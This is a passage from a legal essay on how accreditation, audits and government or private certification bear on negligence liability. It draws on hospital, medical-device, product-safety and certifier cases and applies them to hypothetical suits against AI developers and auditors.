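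### Why a broken standard is worth more than a certificate

Written standards seem to help claimants more than accreditation helps hospitals. A claimant can rely on the one requirement that matches her injury. The jury in *Darling* considered about thirty alleged failures, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict after examining only two. Proof that the hospital had met many of the other standards would not have prevented liability. Wiet, who was general counsel of Northwestern Memorial, the hospital in *Niven*, for almost twenty years, calls this feature of the law "particularly lethal" for hospitals.

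A hospital that relies on accreditation to show reasonable care has to argue from a general finding to a particular event. The survey may have taken place two years before the injury, and the surveyors may never have looked at the relevant ward. The claimant can also point out how often accreditors miss serious problems.

Accredited hospitals have also agreed to follow the standards, so they can hardly tell a jury that a required precaution was unknown or impractical. The same applies to precautions in their own policies. The American Medical Association warns that the Joint Commission holds organizations to their own policies, even when these are stricter than its standards. Suppose a standard lets nurses check a patient every four hours, but the hospital's policy says every hour. If the patient dies after three hours without a check, the claimant will cite the policy. Unfortunately, this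 gives hospitals a reason to write less demanding policies.

The reported cases may exaggerate claimants' advantage. Judges write opinions when the parties dispute a claim, an exhibit or an instruction, but a jury that finds for a hospital because it was impressed by the accreditation gives no reasons. Nobody seems to know how often that happens. Compliance with a specific standard can also be good evidence for the defence. If a standard requires hourly checks and the records show that the nurses made them, the hospital has a much stronger defence than accreditation alone would provide.

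### When breaking a rule is negligence in itself

Claimants would prefer a stronger rule, negligence per se, under which breaching a safety requirement is itself negligence and the jury does not have to decide whether the defendant behaved reasonably. Section 14 of the Restatement applies this rule when a defendant violates, without excuse, a statute designed to prevent the type of accident that happened and to protect a group that includes the victim. Courts often treat regulations the same way, although some states treat the breach of a statute or regulation as only evidence of negligence.

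Breaching a private accreditation standard is not ordinarily negligence per se, because the standard is not a law. The argument is stronger for a Medicare condition, which is a federal regulation. Mr Okafor, the hypothetical patient who died on a ward with too few night nurses, was the kind of person Medicare's nursing condition protects, and his death was the kind of harm it is meant to prevent.

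His family would still have trouble. The condition requires adequate numbers of nurses, and deciding whether the number was adequate is much the same as deciding whether it was reasonable. Traffic laws work better for this purpose because a driver either stopped at the red light or did not. The hospital could also argue that Congress wrote the conditions to decide which hospitals Medicare should pay, not to create damages claims. *Darling* gives the family little help, since the court treated even the state's licensing regulations only as evidence.

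Congress added another obstacle in 2015. The U.S. Code's *Rule of construction regarding health care providers*, which covers Medicare law, provides that a standard under a federal health care provision "shall not be construed to establish the standard of care" in a malpractice suit. CRICO's *Doc Fix Bill Might Improve Patient Safety Too* described this wording as malpractice protection soon after it passed.

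The section makes a negligence per se claim based on a Medicare condition very difficult. It probably still lets an expert cite the condition as evidence of good practice, because evidence that helps a jury identify the standard of care does not "establish" it. A hospital might argue that the section also covers the Joint Commission's standards because CMS has recognized them. Even then, an expert could probably still cite those standards, since *Darling* never allowed them to establish the standard of care.

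Under the corresponding rule for defendants, in section 16 of the Restatement, compliance with a statute is evidence of reasonable care, but a jury can still find that the defendant should have taken further precautions. This is because statutes usually set minimum requirements, and legislators cannot foresee every situation in which more is necessary. The main exception is for a precaution that would have broken the law.

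Deemed status should count for less than compliance, because a hospital can have deemed status while breaching several conditions. If proof that a hospital met a federal rule does not settle whether it was negligent, proof that the government treated it as having met the rule should not settle it either.

### Why doctors get more deference

The hospital in *Darling* asked for something close to the rule that protects doctors. In most malpractice cases against a doctor, professional custom is the standard of care, not just evidence of it. A doctor who followed accepted practice will normally win, even if the jurors think the practice was too lax. The usual justification is that jurors cannot judge medical decisions for themselves, so the claimant must call another doctor to explain what the profession expects.

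Hospital accreditation standards do not necessarily change what the law expects of a doctor. In *Klein v. Dietz* (1998), another case in Relias Media's survey, a plastic surgeon removed moles from a patient's back and chest and threw the tissue away. Two years later the chest mole grew back as a melanoma that had already spread, and the patient died a month after seeking treatment. At the time, the Joint Commission required hospitals to send such tissue to a pathologist, but the surgeon had operated in his office. The Ohio trial court excluded the standard as irrelevant, and the appeals court agreed.

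The ruling follows the scope of the standard but is not very satisfying. A pathologist could have examined tissue from an office just as well, and the hospital rule was at least some evidence that the test was feasible and worth doing. Under the ordinary approach to custom, the jury could have heard about the rule and then considered whether an office was different.

AI developers would struggle to claim the deference that doctors receive. Courts hold aircraft manufacturers and chemical companies to ordinary reasonable care, even though they too have technical knowledge that jurors lack. AI development also has no licensing system or long-settled body of practice comparable to medicine's. Hand's warning about a trade that lags behind is especially relevant because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and deferring to their custom would let a few competitors set their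 own legal standard.

### A developer that passes, fails or refuses an audit

Passing an audit would give an AI developer some evidence of reasonable care if the audit covered the conduct at issue. In Ms Ruiz's suit over the prescription checker, the certificate does little to show whether a careful developer would have tested the system on kidney patients' records, because the published standard did not require that test. The jury could decide that the whole standard was too weak. If the auditor had run the test and found no problem, the developer would have much stronger evidence of reasonable care.

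Claimants' lawyers have used this point to argue that AI developers do not need a special defence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) quotes the Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed an early version of SB 813. They said that courts can already consider whether a company followed industry standards, and that if a certifier's standards are good, the company can argue that it met its duty by complying. The ordinary rules do allow this, but a developer cannot know before trial how much weight a jury will give the certificate.

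A failed audit could badly hurt the developer's defense. An auditor's warning about kidney patients would show that the developer knew of the danger, and the auditor's recommendations might show that a remedy was feasible. The failure would matter much less if it concerned something unrelated, such as the security of the developer's offices. Neither kind of failure would automatically make the developer liable.

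It is unclear whether Ruiz could obtain the report. The privileges that protect hospital surveys come mostly from health care statutes, which may not cover a software company's audits. The company might hire the auditor through its lawyers and claim that the report is part of their confidential advice, but a court could reject that claim if the audit was routine business or required by law. Legislators will probably hear the same argument for confidentiality that persuaded the Illinois courts. If they accept it, they should at least consider barring a developer from showing the jury a favourable certificate while withholding the report it is based on.

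A developer that refuses any audit is in roughly the same position as the tug owner. Once some companies have accepted outside audits, as six did in the September 2026 accord, a claimant can argue that those companies were right and the others were too lax. The argument is stronger if audits are affordable and have found real problems, and weaker if the developer can show that its own testing was equally good. If a state required the audit, Ruiz might also argue that refusing it was negligence in itself, but a court would ask whether the legislature meant the requirement to prevent injuries like hers.

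Ruiz would also have to prove that the missing audit caused her injury. In *The T. J. Hooper* the connection was direct, since a working radio would have received the forecast and a prudent master would have sought shelter. But an auditor might have examined the prescription checker for weeks without thinking of kidney patients. The developer could cite the hospital accreditors' record to argue that an audit would probably have missed the problem. She would therefore have a stronger case if she relied on the missing test rather than the missing audit.

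## When does approval become a defence by statute?

Without a statute, courts treat approval as evidence of care, but a legislature can make it a defence. American legislatures have done this for several products outside AI, usually where a government agency has approved the product or written the safety standard. In the table, FDA is the Food and Drug Administration and DHS is the Department of Homeland Security.

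| Law | Who approves | Depth of review | What the defendant gains | How a claimant can overcome it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, quick clearance | FDA | Comparison with an older device | No bar to a design claim | Nothing to overcome |
| Medical devices, full approval | FDA | Safety and effectiveness | A bar to most claims | Prove that the maker broke FDA rules |
| Michigan's drug immunity (repealed) | FDA | Safety and effectiveness | Immunity | Prove fraud on the FDA or bribery |
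| Texas product presumption | Nobody, but an agency writes the standard | Of the standard, not the product | Presumption of no liability | Prove that the standard was inadequate or that the maker misled the government |
| Anti-terrorism designation | DHS | Evidence that the technology works | A cap on damages | Show that the Act does not apply |
| Anti-terrorism certification | DHS | Design, performance and safety | Presumption of a complete defence | Prove fraud or wilful misconduct in the application |
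| Ohio data security defence | Nobody | None before the lawsuit | A complete defence to certain claims | Dispute that the company met the standard |

### A pacemaker lead and a balloon catheter

Congress gave the FDA power over new medical devices in 1976, after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive, caused serious infections and several deaths. Makers of the riskiest devices, such as heart valves, are supposed to obtain premarket approval. FDA staff spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each application, which includes the maker's studies, designs and manufacturing methods. But a maker can avoid this process if its device is "substantially equivalent" to one that is exempt from it, such as a model sold before 1976. Reviewing a claim of equivalence took an average of 20 hours.

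The 1976 law also forbids states from imposing any "requirement" on a device that is "different from, or in addition to" a federal requirement for it. Two patients who sued the manufacturer Medtronic got opposite results under this clause.

In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let Lora Lohr continue her suit over a pacemaker lead that the FDA had cleared. The lead carries the electrical signal to the heart, and her doctor suspected it had caused the 1990 pacemaker failure that left her needing emergency surgery. The FDA had cleared it in 1982, less than two months after Medtronic applied. The clearance process was "focused on equivalence, not safety", so the FDA had never formally reviewed the lead's design and had not required Medtronic to use it. In a 1982 letter, the FDA had warned Medtronic that clearance did "not in any way denote official FDA approval" and that it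 would be misleading to suggest otherwise.

Charles Riegel's catheter, made by Medtronic, had full premarket approval from the FDA. In 1996 his doctor used it to widen a badly calcified artery, although the label advised against this, and inflated it to ten atmospheres when the limit was eight. The catheter burst, and Riegel needed life support and emergency bypass surgery. In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that he could not sue over the catheter's design or label. The Court said that premarket approval "is federal safety review", not an exemption from it. The FDA had judged this particular design safe enough, and Medtronic could not make a change affecting safety without the FDA's permission.

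The depth of the review mattered because it produced a specific federal decision that a jury could contradict. A New York jury that found the catheter's design unsafe would in effect have required a different design from the one the FDA had approved. But a Florida jury could find Lohr's pacemaker lead unsafe without contradicting anything the FDA had decided.

The defence in *Riegel* depended on the wording of the statute as well as the depth of the FDA's review. The clause covers devices and not drugs, although the FDA also reviews drugs before they go on sale. It bars a lawsuit only if a jury's verdict counts as a state "requirement". Five justices had already accepted in *Lohr* that a verdict does count, and the majority in *Riegel* adopted their view. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, thought Congress had passed the law to protect patients and would not have taken away their right to sue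 without saying so. Justice Stevens agreed with her about the history but voted with the majority because of the text.

The majority also defended the result as policy, arguing that a jury sees only the patient a device injured, while the FDA must also weigh the patients it saved. Ginsburg answered by citing a former FDA chief counsel's warning that even the most thorough review can miss a danger. Both points are sound, and the choice between them depends on whether keeping useful devices on sale justifies leaving an occasional injury uncompensated.

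A patient can still sue despite the bar if the maker broke the FDA's rules, for example by using a weaker material than the FDA had approved. The bar also covers only devices that went through full review, and few do. In 2005 the FDA approved 32 devices this way and cleared 3,148 by the quicker route, so about 1 percent of that year's devices gained the stronger protection.

### Michigan's immunity for drugs

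In 1995 Michigan made FDA approval a defence for drug makers, which Congress had not done. A company was not liable for injuries from an approved drug as long as the drug and its label matched the approval. The main exceptions were for a company that had bribed an official or had withheld or misrepresented information that would have changed the FDA's decision.

The fraud exception was hard to use. In 2004 the federal appeals court that covers Michigan held that a claimant could rely on it only if the federal government had found fraud. Another appeals court disagreed, and the Supreme Court split four to four in 2008, which left the conflict unresolved. The immunity also protected companies when a danger became clear only after approval. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks. Patients elsewhere sued, but Michigan patients generally could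 not. The legislature repealed the immunity in 2023.

### A seat belt that federal rules allowed

Federal law requires cars to meet safety standards but also provides that meeting them does not exempt a manufacturer from common-law liability. Texas gives compliance more weight. Since 2003, its courts have had to presume that a manufacturer is not liable for a product's design if the design met a mandatory federal standard that "governed the product risk" that caused the injury. The claimant can rebut the presumption by proving that the standard was inadequate to protect the public or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the government or misrepresented it.

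*American Honda Motor Co., Inc. v. Sarah Milburn*, decided by the Supreme Court of Texas in 2024, shows how much this can matter. Milburn, aged 23, was an Uber passenger in the middle of the back row of a Honda minivan. Her seat belt hung from the ceiling, and somebody had detached its lower anchor so that the seat could fold away. She buckled the belt across her chest without realizing that it left her lap unrestrained. A truck hit the van, which overturned, and the belt caught her neck, leaving her quadriplegic.

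Milburn's lawyers ran tests in which 50 of 53 people made the same mistake with the belt. The jury found Honda negligent and put her damages at about $37 million. It also found that the belt met the federal standard but that the standard was inadequate, which rebutted the presumption. After deductions, the trial court ordered Honda to pay just under $26 million.

The state supreme court reversed this, and Milburn got nothing from Honda. The court reasoned that proving a design dangerous could not be enough to show that the standard was inadequate. Otherwise a claimant could rebut the presumption by proving the case she already had to prove, and the presumption would be worthless. Milburn had to show what was wrong with the federal road safety agency's decision. The agency had published its reasons in 2004, when it expressly allowed this type of belt, and had weighed the risk of misuse against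 cost and cargo space. One of Milburn's experts had read neither the standard nor its history, and the other did little more than disagree with the agency's conclusion.

The court said a claimant could still succeed by showing that the agency had overlooked a risk, considered only cost, or weighed the evidence badly. New accident data might also show that an old standard was no longer good enough. Devine dissented in *American Honda Motor Co., Inc. v. Sarah Milburn*, arguing that the legislature had left this judgment to juries, "not federal bureaucrats". The majority was right that a presumption has to add something to the ordinary burden of proof. But an injured passenger in Texas now has to challenge the regulator's work as well as the car maker's, and will usually need another expert to do it.

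The presumption applies only if the standard covers the risk that allegedly caused the injury. In a 2014 case against Kia, an air bag had failed to open, allegedly because of faulty wiring. The car met the federal standard for how well air bags protect people in a crash test, but that standard did not address how often air bags fail to open, so the court refused to apply the presumption. Ms Ruiz, the hypothetical patient injured by a certified prescription checker, would argue that the published testing standard likewise did not address her risk, because it did not mention kidney patients. The developer would reply with another example from the Kia case, that the presumption does apply if a standard requires two air bags and the claimant says the car needed a third. A court would have to decide whether the testing standard covered drug safety as a whole but left out a kidney test, or did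 not cover the risk to kidney patients at all.

The Texas court listed ten other states with similar presumptions, including Michigan, which kept a general one for products that meet government standards. Of those ten, only Oklahoma and Kansas specify how to rebut the presumption. Oklahoma uses the same words as Texas, but Kansas requires the claimant to prove that a reasonably prudent seller could and would have taken additional precautions, which is close to the burden in an ordinary negligence case. The presumption that took away Milburn's entire award in Texas might therefore have made little difference in Kansas.

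### Protection for anti-terrorism products

After September 11, 2001, Congress worried that companies would not sell security products if lawsuits over one attack could bankrupt them. The SAFETY Act of 2002 lets DHS protect sellers from liability at two levels. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* lists, among the criteria for protection, a substantial likelihood that the technology would not be deployed without that protection. The Act is therefore partly meant to induce companies to sell, whereas the Texas presumption rests on the idea that a manufacturer should be able to rely on a federal safety standard.

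The lower level, designation, caps the seller's liability at an amount of insurance that DHS sets. It also rules out punitive damages and limits damages for pain and suffering to claimants who were physically hurt. According to DHS's *Designations*, the seller has to show effectiveness in operational testing or earlier use, and approval normally lasts five years.

Certification, the higher level, can remove liability altogether. DHS must conduct a "comprehensive review" of the product's design and decide whether the product will perform as intended and is safe to use. According to Nixon Peabody's *DHS SAFETY Act key insights on compliance and application process* (2024), the department needs "high confidence" that the product will remain effective. Once a product is certified, a court presumes that the seller has the government contractor defence, which normally protects companies that build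 equipment to the government's specifications. The Act extends this defence to sales to private customers. Under DHS guidance reported in Inside Government Contracts' *OSAI Issues Guidance on the Government Contractor Defense* (2015), a valid certificate is all the evidence a seller needs for a presumption of dismissal, provided the seller has not made material changes without approval.

The claimant can defeat this presumption only by showing that the seller acted fraudulently or with wilful misconduct in giving DHS information. Proving that DHS did a poor review would not help her. This rule is generous to sellers because DHS depends heavily on them. The seller carries out the safety and hazard analyses, and according to DHS's *FAQs*, the office evaluates the material the seller submits and usually decides within 120 days. For designation, DHS may also consider whether a product is substantially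 equivalent to one it has already designated. In *Lohr*, the Supreme Court thought that kind of comparison proved little about safety, but the statute in that case did not make the comparison the basis of a defence.

DHS approved more than 1,000 technologies in the programme's first 15 years, according to HSToday, which took this as a sign of success. The number shows that sellers want the protection, but not how many would have stayed out of the market without it. Recent entries in DHS's *Approved Technologies* include security guards, the security programme at the Chicago Cubs' baseball stadium and IntelliSee, a deep-learning system that looks for guns in security footage.

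The defence has hardly been tested in court. It applies only to an "act of terrorism", and the Secretary of Homeland Security decides what counts as one. After a gunman fired on a Las Vegas concert from an MGM hotel in October 2017, MGM sued survivors to establish that it was not liable. MGM had no certificate of its own. The Nevada Independent reported that it claimed protection as a "downstream user" because the concert's security company was certified. A lawyer quoted in ABA Journal's *MGM Resorts uses an obscure law* called this the first test of the Act in 15 years and thought MGM was wrong. DHS had not declared the shooting an act of terrorism, and MGM argued that a court could do so instead. In 2019 MGM agreed to pay victims up to $800 million, apparently without a ruling on the Act.

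### Ohio's defence for companies that lose data

In 2018, Ohio passed a law that protects companies without requiring anyone to approve them. *Section 1354.02* of the Ohio Revised Code gives a company an affirmative defence if it creates, maintains and complies with a written cybersecurity programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognized framework. Several of the frameworks come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. The Goering Center's *Ohio's new data protection act* (2019) notes that the law also recognizes the payment card industry's own security standard.

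The defence covers tort claims that poor security led to a data breach. Dickinson Wright's *An Ounce of Prevention is Worth a Pound of Cure* points out that it does not cover claims for breach of contract or claims under other statutes, and that it applies only under Ohio law or in Ohio courts.

The company has to prove at trial that it met the framework and followed its own programme. A certificate from a security auditor could help but would not be conclusive, and customers whose data were stolen could call their own expert to show that the company had ignored half of the programme. If the company proves both points, it wins even if the jury thinks a careful business would have done more. This reverses Judge Hand's rule in *The T. J. Hooper* for companies that follow an approved framework, though the jury still has a good deal to decide because "reasonably conforms" is a loose term.

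No one seems to have published a count of how often companies have pleaded this defence or won with it, so it is hard to tell whether the law has improved security. Limiting liability for cyberattacks remains controversial. NTIA noted that the federal government's 2023 cybersecurity strategy had recommended new liability rules for software, which would have protected careful companies through safe harbors and exposed others to more liability. In November 2026 EPIC's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* opposed a Senate proposal to limit the liability of major technology firms, arguing that AI was already helping people find security flaws at an alarming rate.

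### When the approving body is private

None of these laws lets a private certifier's approval defeat a claim. The payment card industry writes a standard that Ohio recognizes, but a court decides whether the company met it. The closest precedent is Ohio's presumption for accredited hospitals, which a patient can rebut by proving that the hospital did not meet the accreditor's requirements. A claimant cannot rebut a DHS certificate that way, so the private approval is easier to challenge than the public one.

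The difference makes sense because a strict private certifier can lose customers to a more lenient competitor, as the factories' auditors in Gujarat could. The FDA also charges companies for reviewing their devices, but a company that dislikes its decision cannot take the application to a competing agency.

An exception for fraud is a poor safeguard against bad private certificates. It covers an applicant that lies to the certifier, but not an honest applicant that picks a careless certifier. If a legislature copied the SAFETY Act's wording for private certification, a claimant could prove that the certifier had skipped most of its tests and still lose. To prevent this, the statute would have to let claimants challenge the quality of the review even when the applicant had been honest.

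A claimant would also need to see the certifier's reasoning. Milburn lost partly because her experts had not dealt with the road safety agency's reasons, but those reasons were public. A private certifier may keep its reasoning confidential, as hospital accreditors usually do with their surveys. It would be unfair to require claimants to explain what was wrong with a decision they cannot read.

Government approval also restricts a product after it goes on sale. A device maker must report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA and get permission for any change that affects safety, and the FDA can withdraw its approval. A private certifier can write similar terms into its contract, but it may lose a client by enforcing them. Medtronic won *Riegel* partly because the restriction on changes required it to keep selling the design the FDA had reviewed. Such a restriction would be especially awkward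 for AI developers, who often update their models. To get comparable protection, they would have to freeze a model or return to the certifier before each significant update.

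## Can an injured person sue the certifier?

If the law protects a certified developer, an injured person may have nobody left to sue but the certifier. The same can happen when the certified company has no money. A French maker of breast implants went into liquidation two weeks after inspectors uncovered its fraud in March 2010, and thousands of patients sued the company that had certified its work.

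Certifiers usually argue that they have a contract with the firm they inspect and none with the injured person. Manufacturers once made the same argument. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), New York's highest court let a driver sue a car's manufacturer over a defective wooden wheel, although he had bought the car from a dealer, and nearly every other state eventually followed. But Judge Cardozo, who wrote that decision, refused in 1931 to let a lender sue accountants over a careless audit. He feared "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The lender had lost only money, and courts are still much more willing to allow a suit without a contract when someone is physically hurt.

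### Two ways around the missing contract

The broader claim treats an inspection as a service that protects strangers. Under section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a person who undertakes a service for someone else, and should recognize that a third person's safety depends on it, can be liable for physical harm if he performs it carelessly. The injured person must also show one of three things:

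- The carelessness increased the risk of the harm.
- The inspector had taken over a duty that its client owed to the injured person.
- The harm happened because the client or the injured person relied on the inspection.

The other claim is negligent misrepresentation, which concerns what the certifier told people. Under section 311, someone who carelessly gives false information can be liable for physical harm that results when another person reasonably acts on it, even if the victim is someone else. Ms Ruiz never saw the certificate for the prescription checker, but the pharmacy may have bought the system because of it. A certifier should expect a wrong certificate to endanger a pharmacy's customers.

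She would have difficulty proving that the certificate was false. If it stated only that the system met the published standard, and the system did meet it, the statement was true even though the standard did not cover kidney patients. She would have a stronger claim under section 324A if she could show that the certifier had undertaken to check more than the standard required or had been careless in writing the standard.

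People who lose only money have a narrower claim, under section 522. The law firm Severson describes a shopper who alleged that a certifier had falsely approved poultry as humanely raised. She had no physical injury, so she could not use section 311, and section 522 covers only a limited group for whom the certifier supplied the information.

### A fire extinguisher and a pair of shoes

In January 1963, Allen Hempstead was helping put out a fire at the Virginia apartment complex where he worked when a colleague's fire extinguisher exploded and injured him. Its label said "Tested 500 pounds" and carried the name of Underwriters' Laboratories, a non-profit testing company. Hempstead sued both the manufacturer and Underwriters' Laboratories.

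In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corporation* (1967), the federal court in Delaware found no earlier decision about a testing company's liability to a stranger. Underwriters' Laboratories argued that it did not approve designs but only tested products against its standards and listed those that passed. The judge called this "straining at words". He predicted that a Virginia court would apply section 324A, because careless approval of the design had "obviously increased the risk" to Hempstead, and he refused to end the case before trial. He assumed for the motion that the company was negligent, so the decision does not establish that it was.

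His test for increased risk was a little too easy to meet. He compared the danger after a careless inspection with the danger after a careful one, and by that measure every careless inspection increases the risk. A stricter court might ask whether Hempstead would have been safer with no inspection. He had a good answer to that, because the county's fire code let officials accept an extinguisher listed by a recognized laboratory, and the listing had helped to put this one in the building.

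The leading misrepresentation case is *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969). A woman slipped on her vinyl kitchen floor in shoes she had bought that day. She said she had chosen them because they carried the seal of Good Housekeeping magazine, which told readers it satisfied itself that the products it advertised were "good ones". She alleged that the magazine had tested the shoes carelessly or not at all.

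The California Court of Appeal let her claim continue. The magazine had taken money for the seal and lent its reputation to the shoes, so it owed buyers ordinary care in deciding what to endorse. But the court rejected strict liability because the magazine had at most claimed to examine samples, and holding it liable for one bad pair from a sound design would be unfair. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the same court refused to hold a magazine liable for merely carrying an advertisement.

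A developer's customers could rely on *Hanberry* if an AI certifier sells a badge for use in marketing. A confidential report to the developer's board is much less similar to the facts of that case.

### One blood-bank association, two results

William Snyder had heart surgery in New Jersey in August 1984 and contracted HIV from a transfusion. A baby known in court as N.N.V. had heart surgery in San Diego that December and was also infected. No direct blood test for HIV was on the market yet, but some blood banks were screening donors with a hepatitis test, because many people at high risk of AIDS had also had hepatitis. Both patients sued the American Association of Blood Banks, which had not recommended the hepatitis test to its members.

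Snyder won after an eight-week trial. The jury found the association 30 percent responsible for damages of $1.35 million, so it owed $405,000. The state's highest court upheld the award in *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996). The court found that the association had "sought and cultivated" responsibility for the safety of blood. The director of the local blood bank called the association's standards "basically the Bible", and he and his medical director testified that they would have used the test if the association had recommended it. The jury also heard evidence from inside the association, including a January 1983 report by one of its doctors, who wrote that "the most we can do in this situation is buy time".

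New Jersey's health department had an arrangement much like deemed status. When it renewed a blood bank's licence, it accepted the association's inspection report in place of its own inspection. The association argued that its large public role meant it should not owe a duty to individual patients, but the court thought its power was a reason to impose the duty.

N.N.V. lost before trial. In *N.N.V. v. American Assn. of Blood Banks* (1999), the California Court of Appeal held that the association owed him no duty and criticized the New Jersey court for judging with hindsight. As the law firm Reed Smith (2000) noted, the court avoided section 324A and instead weighed California's general factors for deciding when a duty exists.

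The two courts defined foreseeability differently. The New Jersey court asked whether the association should have foreseen that transfusions could spread AIDS, and by 1984 the association plainly should have. The California court asked whether the association should have foreseen that the hepatitis test would make blood safer. A San Francisco study had found no useful correlation between the test's results and AIDS rates, and some experts feared that free testing would attract infected donors. N.N.V. also had no evidence that the test would have excluded the man whose blood infected him.

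California's question was the better one, because Snyder's case was also about the failure to recommend a particular test. But the California court answered it without a trial, even though the experts disagreed. One estimated that the test might have prevented 21 percent of transfusion cases, and others thought the association was negligent for not recommending it. Juries normally resolve disagreements like that. In ruling on whether the association owed a duty, the court seems to have decided whether it was careless.

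### Bad standards and bad inspections

The *N.N.V.* decision does not protect careless inspectors, even in California. In *FNS Mortgage Service Corp. v. Pacific General Group* (1994), a plumbing association had kept a company's plastic pipes on its approved list after finding them defective. Building inspectors relied on the list, and the association was liable under section 324A. The *N.N.V.* court distinguished that case because nobody claimed that the blood-bank association had inspected a particular blood bank badly.

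This distinction is sensible. An inspector that skips a test or ignores a failed one has not done what it undertook to do, and a jury can judge that fairly easily. A body choosing between disputed tests may choose carefully and still be wrong. But *Snyder* shows that at least one state will hold a standard-setter liable if it resists the evidence for too long. An AI certifier that writes and applies its own tests could face both kinds of claim.

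Suits against hospital accreditors are harder to win. Mr Okafor's family could argue that the Joint Commission overlooked the shortage of night nurses, but the survey took place eighteen months before his death, the hospital ran the ward, and the family might never obtain the survey report. In 2017 several West Virginia municipalities sued the Joint Commission, claiming that its pain treatment standards had encouraged doctors to overprescribe opioids. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2020, largely because doctors' own decisions and other people's acts came between the standards and the municipalities' losses.

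An accreditor might also claim immunity. The dissenting judge in *Snyder* thought the blood-bank association was close enough to a regulator that it should be liable only for bad faith. The majority disagreed because no statute had created the association or given it a mandate. It contrasted the association with a stockbrokers' association that was immune when it disciplined its members under an act of Congress. The Joint Commission is somewhere between the two, since a federal statute recognizes its accreditation but CMS makes the final decision. A state that designates AI certifiers should therefore specify whether people can sue them. Otherwise, a certifier may argue that official approval makes it immune.

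### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone breast implants around the world. To sell them in Europe, it needed approval from a notified body, a private certifier that an EU country has designated for the purpose. PIP hired the German company TÜV Rheinland to assess its quality system and examine the design file for its implants. TÜV approved the system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times.

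The design file specified a gel made by Nusil, an American supplier. From October 2002, PIP secretly filled implants with an unapproved gel instead. Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) describes this gel as industrial-grade silicone. French health inspectors discovered the substitution in March 2010. The unapproved gel could cause inflammation and the implants tended to rupture early, so the health ministry advised women to have them removed. French courts later convicted PIP's managers of fraud and found that TÜV was one of their victims.

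TÜV argued that its job was to check PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland adds that PIP gave TÜV's auditors extensive false paperwork and systematically hid the other gel.

A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV for 40,000 euros, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what European law required. The EU court ruled in *Schmitt* in February 2017 that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But the notified body must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations if there are signs that a device may not comply. The court accepted that the rules were meant to protect patients, but left each country to decide when a certifier must pay them.

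The German court then rejected Schmitt's claim because it found no sign that should have alerted TÜV. In 2020, in another PIP case, it held that a notified body can be liable to patients under German law if it breaks the device rules, and sent the case back to a lower court. The principle that French claimants relied on therefore also applies under German law.

French courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon ordered TÜV to pay 53 million euros to six distributors and 1,600 women, according to DW's *French court rules against regulator TUV Rhineland*. An appeals court cleared TÜV in 2015, so hundreds of women had to return their money. France's highest civil court overturned that decision in 2018 and sent the case to Paris, as the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) recounts. The Paris court found TÜV liable in May 2021, but only for the period from September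 2006 to April 2010, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported.

In 2017, the Toulon court again found against TÜV, in a case brought by nearly 20,000 women. According to *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence upheld this result for 13,456 of them and rejected the claims of 6,205 who could not show that they had received the certified model. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reported that TÜV had to pay each successful claimant 3,000 euros. The Aix court later awarded one group of 13 women an average of 16,555 euros, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

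The highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), gave the fullest explanation of TÜV's fault on May 25, 2023. In 2004 PIP bought no Nusil gel but made about 20,000 implants of the approved model. It had deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its computer records but had not added fake purchases of Nusil. TÜV's auditors admitted they had checked the purchasing department. The court agreed that the mismatch between purchases and production was an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because employees hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming.

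TÜV objected that this was circular, since under *Schmitt* it did not have to examine the purchase records until it had some sign of trouble. It also said the figures would have been complicated to reconcile, because PIP bought many raw materials for many products. The complexity argument is weak because purchases for a whole year were zero. The circularity objection is stronger, and the French answer to it depends on the auditors already looking at purchasing. An auditor that had never opened those records might have been safer in court, which is a bad incentive.

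The same judgment set aside the damages. The Aix court had held TÜV responsible for implants certified from April 2001, but the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed the mismatch in November 2004. The case went to Lyon to reassess the damages. In *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) cite two further rulings from 2024 in which the Cour de cassation accepted that the certifier could be liable, and the 2026 edition from Chambers still cites those two as the authorities.

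Dates would matter just as much in a suit against an AI auditor, because Ms Ruiz would have to show that the auditor made its mistake before the pharmacy's version of the prescription checker went on sale.

### A "superior" melon farm

In 2011, cantaloupes from Jensen Farms in Colorado caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection, that killed 33 people and made more than 100 others ill. The farm had hired PrimusLabs to audit its packing house. A subcontractor visited on July 25 and gave it a score of 96 percent and a rating of "superior". The first victims fell ill about a week later.

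Federal inspectors found pools of water on the floor and packing equipment that was difficult to clean. The auditor had noted on the first page of his report that the farm had also stopped using an antimicrobial wash, but this was not a reason to fail the farm under the scoring system. The high score may therefore have reflected a weak standard as well as a weak inspection.

Jensen Farms went bankrupt in 2012, and its owners later pleaded guilty to criminal charges over the contaminated melons. Victims and their families sued the auditor, PrimusLabs, along with the distributor and retailers. PrimusLabs argued that its contract was with the farm and that it owed nothing to people who ate the fruit. Trial judges disagreed about this argument, and the parties settled before a jury could decide whether the audit had been negligent.

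### Would liability make certification better?

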